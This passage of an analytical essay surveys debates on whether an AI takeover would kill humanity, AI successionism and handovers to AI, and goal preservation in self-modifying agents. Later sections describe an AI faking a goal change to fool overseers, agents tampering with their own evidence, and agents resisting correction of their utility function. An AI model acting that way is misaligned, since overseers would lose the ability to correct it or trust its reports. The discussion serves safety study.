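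Christiano found one argument against his view more persuasive. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not intelligent enough to work out exactly when kindness benefited them, but developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent, so longer training might remove the kindness. Christiano answers that this would happen only if kindness lowered an AI's score in training, and that a trace of kindness as small as a millionth would rarely do so.

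One example can't show how common kindness is among minds, but it is evidence against the claim Christiano disputes, that AIs will almost certainly have none. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50 percent.

### What a weight of one in a million buys

An AI could care about people and still give them nothing. Suppose an agent has *R* units of resources, gives *h* units to human flourishing and spends the rest on its other goals. It puts a weight *w* of one in a million on flourishing. If its utility is linear, each unit adds as much as the one before:

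*U* = *wh* + (1 − *w*)(*R* − *h*).

Moving a unit to humans gains the agent 0.000001 and loses it 0.999999. The same is true of every unit, so humans get nothing. They would also get nothing at a weight of 49 percent, because the agent always does better by putting the next unit into the goal with the larger weight.

Now suppose its utility is logarithmic:

*U* = *w* ln *h* + (1 − *w*) ln(*R* − *h*).

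Each extra unit now adds less to a goal the more that goal already has. An extra unit adds about *w*/*h* if it goes to humans and (1 − *w*)/(*R* − *h*) if it goes to the other goals. The agent does best when these are equal, which happens at *h* = *wR*, so humans get one unit out of a million. If humans had only half a unit, giving them a little more would be worth about twice as much to the agent as giving it to the other goals. If they had two units, it would be worth about half as much.

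A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so this agent regards a future without any human flourishing as infinitely bad. That is a lot to assume about a mind that hardly cares. Other curves give very different shares for the same weight:

| How utility grows with resources | Share that goes to humans |
|---|---|
| In proportion to them (linear) | None |
| With their square root | About a trillionth |
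| With their logarithm | A millionth |
| As −1 divided by the resources, so that it levels off | About a thousandth |

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping them only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their brains, might take about a trillionth. The logarithmic agent would therefore give up at least a thousand times what living humans need, while the square-root agent might give up only enough for the uploads.

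The linear agent would act differently if its other goals had limits. Suppose those goals need 600,000 of the million units and gain nothing from any more. The agent then gives the remaining 400,000 to humans, however small their weight, because it has no better use for those units. But this requires every goal with a larger weight to have such a limit. If a single goal with a weight of two in a million were unlimited, the agent would spend the whole remainder on it. It would also keep the whole remainder from humans if it wanted to hold it in reserve.

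A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI whose care for humans works like a fixed penalty for each death. The AI loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion points by killing 8 billion people, so it would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing them.

Suppose an AI would give up about 8 million stars, but no more, to spare humanity. If it can reach a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, that is about one part in 12 trillion of the total. A delay that lost it a billionth of the total would lose it a whole galaxy, so it would kill everyone to avoid the delay.

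Christiano's comparison with what people spend on the environment therefore depends on the AI's care growing with its wealth. Greenblatt expects that kind of care, and points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. He is probably right, though nobody has ever faced that choice.

### Cheap things that people don't pay for

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a powerful AI could keep humans alive with a small fraction of its resources. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website for their book, they note that Earth catches only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny amount for something that can harvest stars. But hardly anyone gives the nearest anthill the sugar it would need to live in plenty, even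 though the sugar would be cheap.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its share of sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault would refuse.

Both comparisons show that even a small sacrifice needs a motive, which Christiano never disputed. They are weaker evidence about whether an AI would have one. Arnault can ignore a letter asking for $77 without hurting anyone, but an AI that took Earth's sunlight would kill everyone on it. A closer comparison would be killing a stranger to gain $77, which most people wouldn't do even if they could get away with it. The anthill comparison is harder to dismiss, since builders destroy anthills to make room for garages and don't think about it afterwards.

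Greenblatt gives three reasons why even an AI with a suitable motive might not act on it. The AI might be so impatient that it saw a month's delay as a significant loss. Several AIs might be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never get around to something it cared about so little, as often happens with people and organizations.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He includes motives that come from trade, such as the hope that aliens would pay for living humans. He puts the chance that a small motive would not be enough at about 20 percent, so the chance that an AI would have a motive and that it would be enough is roughly 70 percent.

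People could still die in the takeover itself, because killing them might help the AI win, and a weak preference for keeping them alive would not outweigh that advantage. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the numbers are useful mainly for showing which steps matter.

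Greenblatt traces most of the extinction risk to the AI's industrial expansion, while Christiano thinks the most likely cause is conflict between powerful AIs. Moving a few days faster would gain a civilization almost nothing, but it could decide a war. Soares expects less fighting because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner could be kind without risking defeat, and its motives would matter even more.

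### Caring in the wrong way

Soares told Christiano that he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doubted that this would save actual humans. Conservationists might keep a forest but remove the parasites that torment its animals, and an AI that treated people similarly could end up with an improved imitation of humanity.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a small preference for "free people getting what they want". They still expect its other preferences to distort this one, because a mind doesn't satisfy each of its preferences separately.

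When an AI can satisfy a weak preference in several ways, its stronger preferences determine which one it chooses. For example, suppose an AI slightly prefers that people get what they want and also likes things to be orderly. It could supply what people want, or change people so that they want whatever is easy to supply. Changing people takes fewer resources and is more orderly, so the AI will do that unless its slight preference is specifically about what people want now.

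The AI would also have to interpret the preference. It might grant any wish without safeguards, which would end humanity the first time someone wished for that. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, even if those values came to seem wrong thousands of years later. Or it might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous.

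Yudkowsky and Soares call these "examples" rather than predictions, and they expect that no such preference will arise. The examples show that an AI could care in many wrong ways, but not that it probably would.

Their list contains seven such failures. If an AI had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each one, independently, it would have about a 48 percent chance of avoiding all seven. With a 50 percent chance for each, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding them all. The list gives no reason to prefer either figure, or to treat the failures as independent. An AI that understood what people mean by help, and wanted to help in that sense, would probably avoid most of the failures at once.

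Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in a footnote, writing that people wouldn't need to list every human value if they could make an AI want whatever humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. They think people might manage this one day, but not with present methods, which grow AIs that nobody understands. So the number of possible mistakes matters less than whether training can give an AI that one goal, which can't be determined by listing mistakes.

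Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes checking whether the help is welcome. People who try to help creatures and find that the creatures hate it usually try something else. They don't need a complete theory of what the creatures would want after ideal reflection.

Checking with people would help with some of the failures more than others. People living under the frozen values of the 2020s would complain, and an AI that listened could relent. People given unguarded wishes would be delighted at first, and their complaints might come too late. Someone whose mind the AI had edited might object beforehand and be content afterwards. Checking therefore protects people least when the AI's help changes the people it consults. Soares similarly pointed out that a species might approve every step of a process and still reach an outcome it would have rejected at the start.

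One way to avoid that is to interfere less. The blog post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that humans obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics doesn't coerce their will. A superintelligence could likewise control the world while letting weaker minds make their own decisions. The post adds that an AI which decided to keep humanity would have no reason to do it badly. This removes the fear of clumsy help, but an AI that wanted to edit people would do that competently too.

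Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the debate, worried that an AI's care for humans might not survive reflection. People once took the wishes of gods and spirits seriously, and many stopped because they came to think the idea was confused. An AI that thought long enough about "what existing humans want" might decide that this idea was confused too. An AI that cared about humans would have a reason to guard against this change if it foresaw it, but it might not.

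By the end of the exchange, Soares had become somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep and warp people instead of killing them. This narrowed the disagreement less than it might seem, because Greenblatt counts turning people into something very different without their informed consent as death. Christiano's arguments give reasonable grounds to doubt that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but much weaker grounds to expect that people would flourish by their own standards. For that, the AI's small preference would have to be the right kind as well as strong enough.

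### Humans as objects of interest

Musk's hope depends only on curiosity, not on care. But an AI can learn about the world without valuing discovery for its own sake. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares distinguishes the enjoyment of finding things out, the drive that evolution used to make animals explore, and the exploring itself. An AI needs to explore to be effective, but that doesn't mean it will have the drive or the enjoyment.

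An AI could decide what to investigate without feeling curiosity, by calculating what the information is likely to be worth. Suppose digging up an odd patch of ground uses 2 units of resources and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of uncovering something worth 5,000 units. The average gain is 5 units, 3 more than the digging uses, so the AI digs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that an AI could also study past surprises, learn which kinds of oddity tend to lead to something valuable, and set aside some time for those. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can estimate the value of a complete surprise.

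One commenter on Soares's post expected AIs to have curiosity drives anyway, because they help a learning system improve before it is clever enough to plan its own learning. Another compared curiosity with play and argued that AIs may need neither. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but a robot cat could start with the skills of every earlier robot cat. The dispute is open, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

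If the curiosity is only instrumental, the AI will eventually stop studying people, as the diner stops trying new restaurants. If it is a final goal, people still have to compete with everything else the AI could study or make.

Musk argued to Patel that an AI that destroyed humanity would gain only a minuscule number of extra robots, all identical to those it already had, and would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into.

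Musk assumes that interest has diminishing returns, so the billionth robot adds almost nothing while the only human civilization adds a good deal. If so, humans only have to be interesting enough to justify the few resources needed to keep them, not the most interesting thing in the universe. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's reply in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* that humans would come nowhere near the top on any concrete measure of what an AI seeks. But Musk compares humans with one more identical robot, which is weak competition. An AI that loved variety would use Earth for the most interesting new thing it could design.

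An AI that is interested in humans might also treat them badly. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually turns out badly for the flies. An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have sometimes raised colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments once they found out.

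Alexander adds that developers can't be sure what a system trained to act curious has learned to want. By some formal measures of complexity, random noise is more complex than a person, because it has no shorter description. An AI that had learned to seek complexity in this sense might explore jungles and moons during training and later replace people with noise. Like the list of ways to care wrongly, these cases show what could happen but not how likely it is.

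An AI might instead value humans as part of its own history. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that it could do so by preserving people's brains or keeping a file of how their atoms were arranged. Linguists can record every word of a dying language, but nobody makes jokes in it after the last speaker dies. A record of humanity would likewise keep facts about what mattered to people, but those things would no longer matter to anyone.

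In Musk's version, the AI is supposed to want to see what humanity does next, so a record of humanity would not be enough. It might not need living people, though. Alexander suggests that an AI might use fewer resources by simulating crude versions of them, like the citizens in the game SimCity, who are little more than a set of preferences about traffic.

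## Whether a successor's own goals could carry significance

A future without people might still matter a great deal if the successor's own life mattered. That depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the successor would experience anything, whether any experiences it had would be good, and whether its projects would be worth anything if they were not human projects.

Whether a successor is conscious, whether its life goes well and whether its goals are worthwhile are separate questions. A successor might be conscious and miserable. Another might feel nothing but fill the galaxies with happy creatures because it had learned that aim from people. A third might sort pebbles contentedly forever, and people could disagree about whether that was a waste.

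In a post about unaligned AI, meaning AI that isn't trying to do what people want, Christiano drew a related distinction between the claim that people ought to prevent an AI's suffering and the claim that they should be glad to see its preferences fulfilled. He worried that compassionate people would argue for the first and think they had shown the second, though a being such as a toddler can deserve care without being fit to govern.

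### The case for a worthy successor

Some successionists mainly object to human conceit. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, once asked an audience to imagine that AIs take over and kill everyone. He asked whether this would be so bad, since humans had also replaced their predecessors, and called it "kind of arrogant" to think that the human form should last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website.

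Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly holds a similar view, though both accounts cited here are secondhand. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In a New York Times account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans.

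Neither argument is strong. The fact that humans had predecessors suggests that they may have successors, but not that the successors will be an improvement. Competition guarantees only that the successors best at winning will win, and they may not be better in other ways.

Faggella has a better argument, because he names what a successor would have to carry on. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes a symposium Faggella held in New York in September 2025. He told the audience that the "flame of consciousness", the capacity for experience and moral value, may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch that carries it now. He asked why people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and create kinds of bliss and value that people can't imagine.

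Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape US AI policy. They wanted different things. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept a future with no human survivors, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

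Faggella's argument fails by his own standard if the successor feels nothing. The researcher's argument doesn't require the successor to feel anything, so a mere record of humanity would satisfy it. The cosmologist Martin Rees sets the same condition as Faggella in an interview on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, titled *Martin Rees: If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander wants AI successors to have more than consciousness. He would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly many distinct individuals, and he considers whether they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He expects some of these to develop whatever goal an AI has, since even a paperclip maximizer would study physics to build better machines, but others, such as music, might not.

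The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks that few people want AI to replace humanity, but that those who do are very influential. Musk's position has become less clear since he argued with Page. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people. Musk didn't say what would happen to people afterwards.

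Others in the same circles want humans to turn themselves into something else, for instance by uploading their minds. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that this would also end the biological species, because ordinary humans would be useless to the new beings and would use up resources they wanted. This is the same argument as the one about optimizers, and it also fails if the new beings have a little care of the right kind. Beings who used to be human seem more likely than optimizers to have it.

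### Loving strange minds and expecting none

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with much of what successionists say about alien minds. They care about the welfare of minds that run on transistors and have nothing like human values, they think humanity should build superintelligence someday, and they don't want to lock in the values of the twenty-first century. But they object to building superintelligence soon because they expect a result that would horrify anyone who likes variety, human or not.

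They call people cosmopolitan if they respect and appreciate value systems very different from their own. They argue that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, and that if one of these gained control of the future, it would take the resources needed by every other civilization in its region, including any cosmopolitan ones. So a person who wants a strange and diverse universe has a reason not to hand power to a mind that doesn't want one. They would still welcome a few minds that aren't cosmopolitan in a future with safeguards that stopped those minds from killing their neighbors.

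Soares illustrated this in 2023 with a parable about an engineer who values complexity and takes comfort in thinking that an AI's values will be complex. The AI escapes, burns the biosphere for fuel, and destroys young alien civilizations as it spreads. It fills galaxies with puppet shows in which no two lines are the same. The shows have all the complexity the engineer could want, but no one is left to watch them, because even the AI has had itself taken apart to allow for more shows.

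The parable shows that complexity without experience isn't worth much, but it doesn't show that an AI is likely to want puppet shows. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on their claim about most possible minds for that, but developers don't pick minds at random. The post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people who expect nothing good from an unaligned AI often picture a stereotype, usually the paperclip maximizer, or assume that its preferences will be alien or random. An AI that learned from human writing might want more interesting things.

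Christiano doubts we can safely assume that an AI successor's goals would carry significance. People who trust AI successors tend to think of them as children who will spread through the universe making their own odd kind of art. He thinks it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the same in pursuit of its own odd version of profit. He admits that neither comparison is accurate. But companies will be able to train AIs to seem sympathetic, so such a PepsiCo might strike people as more human than themselves.

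He still thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. Suppose people could run a simulation in which life evolved and built a civilization, and could watch how its members treated others before offering them control of the real world. If that civilization had arisen much as humanity did, he sees little reason to value its future less than a human one. He grants that building an AI this way would be impractical, but the example shows that a different origin doesn't by itself make a successor's projects worthless.

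Christiano also proposed that an AI is a good successor if handing it control would be better than a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that letting unaligned AIs flourish would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align them, though he thought further reflection might move the figure to zero or above 90 percent.

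### Deep Blue and the use of feeling

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Losing the Future* that a successor's universe would probably contain no joy. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and chose those that gave it the best prospect of winning. Rebuilding it to seek pleasure and avoid pain would not have made it play better.

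Yudkowsky and Soares describe pleasure and pain in animals as signals to repeat an action or avoid it. The signals belong to an old learning system, to which evolution later added deliberation. A designer who wanted only good decisions would have no reason to copy this arrangement. If superintelligences don't share even pleasure and pain with humans, Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to share something as elaborate as human consciousness.

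Yudkowsky and Soares also draw on the history of AI. In the 2000s and 2010s, some enthusiasts insisted that scanning a human brain neuron by neuron was the only realistic way to build AI, since nothing else had been shown to work. Engineers then built increasingly general AI without copying a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect other mental functions to be achievable without copying the brain too, because people who come to understand a mental function usually find more ways to perform it.

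A successor could still create joy because it wanted joy to exist. But on their view, an AI that did not start out conscious would probably have no reason to become conscious. A conscious AI might remove its own consciousness, unless being conscious served its goals or it had come to value consciousness for its own sake. Competition between AIs could also lead to the loss of consciousness.

They guess that the chance of a superintelligence caring about consciousness is "significantly less" than 50 percent, and that the chance of it caring about happy experiences is lower still. They don't claim to know whether the most efficient kind of self-reflection is conscious. They also wouldn't be shocked if training produced an AI that valued happiness, since pleasure is a simpler thing to want than humor and an AI might come to want it by chance.

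Deep Blue is good evidence that a machine can play chess without feeling anything. It is weaker evidence about a successor, because Deep Blue didn't reflect on itself or plan for its own future, both of which people associate with consciousness. Efficiency also matters more for what a successor might turn itself into than for what it is at first. Developers train today's AIs partly by reward, which is closer to how animals learn than to how Deep Blue chose its moves.

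But the case for caution doesn't depend on a low estimate. Suppose a successor has an 80 percent chance of creating a future as good as an aligned AI would, and will otherwise leave the universe empty. That successor is worth 0.8 on Christiano's scale, so by his standard even someone this optimistic should refuse to hand over control. The standard is too strict only if the real alternative is worse than a 10 percent risk of extinction, as many people who work on AI think it is.

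### What philosophy can and can't settle

Biology offers some support for Hanson's view that joy is common among minds. Many biologists suspect that octopuses feel pleasure and pain. Their ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago, so if octopuses do have these feelings, feeling may have evolved more than once. That would suggest that feeling is a natural solution for creatures that have to learn what is good for them.

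This is compatible with much of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Feeling could be common among minds that learn as animals do and still disappear from minds that redesign themselves. It is also only partly reassuring, because animals that can feel joy can generally feel pain. A successor that didn't care about suffering might build workers that suffered, if pain turned out to be an efficient way to steer them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that feeling is never the efficient choice, an indifferent successor would at least have little reason to create beings that suffer.

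Philosophers can work out what follows from each possibility. If a future has worth only when someone experiences it, an unconscious successor would be a total loss, even if it produced brilliant mathematics. The loss would be smaller if knowledge or beauty has worth by itself. Philosophers can also test a proposed standard against cases, as Soares did with complexity. But people may still disagree after all this work. Yudkowsky and Soares would call galaxies full of tiny blissful brains a tragedy, and no discovery about AI could prove this to someone who values only pleasure.

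Whether a particular machine feels anything depends on which theory of consciousness is right. According to one family of theories, consciousness is processing information in the right way, so a machine that did this would be conscious whatever it was made of. According to another, consciousness depends on the biology of living brains. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely tied to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. If the biological theories are right, no digital successor could carry Faggella's flame, and people who uploaded themselves would die. Nobody has found a test that decides between the theories.

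This uncertainty affects people's choices long before any handover. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both making unaligned AIs and mistreating AIs. Confining, testing and retraining an AI are sensible precautions in case it is dangerous, but a conscious AI might have good reason to object to them. Successionists are right to take that objection seriously. It would be a reason to treat the AI better or not to build it, but not yet a reason to let it rule.

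### Favoring one's own

Some people object to being replaced, no matter what the successor is like. Samuel writes in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". A mother would not exchange her son for a kinder and cleverer boy, and she doesn't need to show that her son is better. People could feel the same about humanity and its descendants.

This objection has the advantage of not depending on any theory of consciousness. It also doesn't commit anyone to the prejudice that Page saw in Musk, just as a family can refuse to give up its house to more deserving strangers without denying that strangers matter.

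But it persuades only people who feel the attachment, and some successionists feel no closer to humans ten thousand years from now than to AIs. Hanson would add that AIs are descendants too. Attachment also justifies less when it demands more of others. The mother may spend her money on her son rather than on other children, but she may not starve other children to make him richer. Loyalty to humanity is a good reason not to accept extinction, but a much weaker reason to claim every galaxy if other minds could live well in some of them.

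How far human preferences should govern the future is also in doubt. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists, and they find it far from obvious that people should align AIs with human preferences.

### Handing over to AIs that reflect

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog starts from a similar doubt in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest post for the research group Forethought. Almost every past society did things that later ones found monstrous, the blogger argues, so it would be surprising if ours were the exception. The blogger concludes that AIs that revise their values in response to moral argument should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, since they could become wiser, kinder and faster than any human government.

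The argument depends on how much a moral mistake could cost. Totalists think that the best population is the one with the most total welfare. Critical-level theorists think that adding a life improves the world only if that life's welfare is above some level *c*. If each person *i* has welfare *w*ᵢ, the two theories give the value of a population as

total view: Σ*w*ᵢ; critical-level view: Σ(*w*ᵢ − *c*).

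Suppose one population has 100 people with a welfare of 10 each, another has 10,000 people with a welfare of 1 each, and *c* is 2. Totalists score the small population at 1,000 and the large one at 10,000, so they prefer the large one. Critical-level theorists score the small population at 800 and the large one at −10,000, so they think it would be better if the large one had never existed. A civilization that filled the galaxies according to the wrong theory could waste nearly everything or do enormous harm.

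Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world without moral direction would have less than a tenth of the value of one with a good compromise between moral theories, which would itself have less than a tenth of the value of the best world. By these guesses, a world without moral direction would lose more than 99 percent of the possible value. The guesses build in the assumption that value is fragile, and someone who thinks many different futures would be about equally good has much less to gain from a handover.

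People would first need strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming, were excellent at philosophy, had stable preferences and would still change their minds for good reasons. The AIs would also have to be far more intelligent than humans and have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. Humans could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while the AIs decided what to do with the rest.

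One objection to handing power to AIs is that people would lose their say over their own future. The post replies that nearly all future minds will probably be digital, so keeping power from AIs would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. But this reply assumes that those minds have interests. It also has a practical problem. Software is easy to copy, so if every copy had a vote, whoever made the most copies would win.

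It would also be hard to check the AIs' philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at it than the best humans. Philosophers could probably tell whether an AI argued well, but they disagree about population ethics, so they couldn't confirm that it had reached the right answer. The post's case for a handover is that humans are unlikely to find that answer on their own.

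Consciousness is the hardest case. The post argues that digital minds could be so numerous that they would account for nearly all expected welfare even if they probably felt nothing. It cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. If there were a 1 percent chance that such minds could feel, the expected number of feeling minds would be ten trillion per human. An AI that maximized expected welfare would therefore build them. But there would be a 99 percent chance that it had filled the universe, apart from any humans still living around the Sun, with machines that felt nothing.

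By late 2026, people in the AI industry were openly arguing about handovers to AI, under the name "handoverism". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes people who favor a handover from those who welcome extinction. Teslo quotes Alexander as saying that he would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, and asks how anyone could establish that it was, and when the rest of humanity would get to consent. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover.

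*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak both reject the idea of handing control to AIs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejects it. He denied an Axios report that linked him to the idea, though Williams thinks Amodei's writing supports the inference. Barak wants humans to stay in control by monitoring AIs and keeping aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones, but he doesn't think the present course will achieve this. Mowshowitz knows of no stable alternative to a handover except not building superintelligence.

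A reflective successor would also have to stay reflective. An optimizer has a reason to protect its goals from change, but it could keep the open mind that Bentham's Bulldog wants if its final goal were to do whatever is right. It could then give up a mistaken belief about what is right without giving up the goal. Developers would still have to instill that goal and not a close imitation, such as a desire to win moral arguments, and the AI would have to pass it on intact to every system it built.

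## Proofs and selection models: whether agents pass their goals on

Whether a successor passed its goals on to the systems it built would depend on whether it wanted to and whether it could. The usual argument that it would want to comes from AI researcher Steve Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008). An agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make 100 paperclips if it stays as it is, and 10 if it rewrites itself to care for people. It rejects the rewrite, even though the rewritten agent might be delighted with its new life, because the present agent values only paperclips.

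An agent that cares for people would refuse to become a paperclip maximizer for the same reason. If it expects 100 people to flourish under its present goals and 10 under the new ones, it keeps the present ones. The reasoning also applies to other agents, so a paperclip maximizer that builds a system to run its factories will want that system to value paperclips too.

Omohundro described three exceptions to goal preservation in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). One is an obscure kind of agent whose goal is about its own goal, such as wanting its stored utility function to equal zero. Another is an agent that saves storage space by deleting parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. Omohundro thought this unlikely, but Moravec's robot companies were in a similar situation, since they kept carrying human laws where those laws hardly ever applied. An AI that never expected to meet a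 person again would, by its own estimate, lose nothing by deleting the part of its utility function about people.

The last exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, concerns threats. An agent can make itself want revenge even when taking revenge would harm it, then show its new goals to its enemies so that they leave it alone. Something similar could work in people's favor. Suppose people can read an AI's goals and will switch off any AI that doesn't care about people. The paperclip maximizer now expects no paperclips if it keeps its current goals and 10 if it comes to care about people, so it rewrites itself to care. It then has a reason to protect that new goal.

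But it would prefer to fake the change. If people catch a fake with probability *p*, faking yields an average of 100(1 − *p*) paperclips, which is more than 10 whenever *p* is below 90 percent. So for a real change to be the AI's better option, people would have to detect false care more than nine times in ten, in an AI that was trying to fool them.

### How an agent judges a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they compared.

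In their model, at each step an agent acts in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. A utility function gives the history so far a score from 0 to 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects from all future steps, with each step counting a fraction γ as much as the one before.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Standing at step *t*, it maximizes the expected value of

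Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ),

where *h*ₖ is the history up to step *k* and the sum covers every step from *t* onward. The other two kinds of agent score the whole future with the utility function they have now:

Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ).

An "ignorant" agent assumes that it will keep following its present plan even if it modifies itself, while a "realistic" agent accounts for how the modification will change its actions.

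Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing AI that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To add some numbers, suppose each step is one game and γ is 0.9. The AI wins 60 percent of its games while it cares about winning and would win 10 percent if it stopped caring. A score of 1 in every future game adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so winning 60 percent is worth 6 and winning 10 percent is worth 1.

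| Kind of agent | Value of staying the same | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

If the agents look after people instead of playing chess, the hedonistic one makes itself content with whatever happens to them. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores. The ignorant agent may destroy its care for people by accident, since it sees no harm in doing so, and only the realistic agent reliably keeps caring about them.

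The proof for the realistic agent first assumes that its present version plans perfectly by its original utility function. The agent could always choose a next version that plans equally well. A version that would act worse after some possible event has a lower expected score, because the agent assigns every possible event a nonzero probability. So the agent never picks such a version, and the version it does pick also plans perfectly by the original utility function. The same reasoning applies to every later choice.

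Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent of this sort will not change its utility function, but he allowed it to rewrite itself only when it would definitely gain by doing so. Everitt and colleagues let the agent choose freely between equally good options and show that its changes are still harmless as judged by its original utility function.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the same utility function the agent maximizes. The theorem also holds only if the agent plans perfectly from the start and knows what every rewrite would do to it, its utility function does not reward or punish rewriting as such, and nobody else reprograms it. No real system meets all these conditions. They also warn that building AI around reward can produce the hedonistic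 kind of agent instead.

Even a perfect realistic agent could keep its goal and still fail people, because it may tamper with its evidence. If the chess player wants to see a message that it has won, it won't change that goal, but it might reprogram the board to display the message. Similarly, an AI that wanted to receive reports of happy people could keep that goal indefinitely and write the reports itself.

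A realistic agent also resists correction. If its makers gave it a slightly wrong utility function, it has the same reason to stop them from repairing that function as to stop anyone from damaging it. Some designers want an AI to start with a rough idea of human values and change its utility function as it learns more. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent of this kind would prefer to modify itself to stop learning, because its later goals would lead it away from its present ones.

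This is a problem for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of repeatedly replacing a robot's objective, because a robot that protects its objective has a reason to interfere with the replacement. A fixed goal of doing what people want would avoid the problem, and so would a fixed goal of doing whatever is right, in the case of a morally reflective AI. In either case, the AI would have to understand the goal correctly from the beginning.

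### Trusting a cleverer successor

Everitt and colleagues' perfect planner can work out what its next version will do. A real AI could not do this for a successor cleverer than itself, just as nobody can predict all of a chess champion's moves without being able to play as well as the champion. It would have to trust its successor for general reasons, without predicting each action. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

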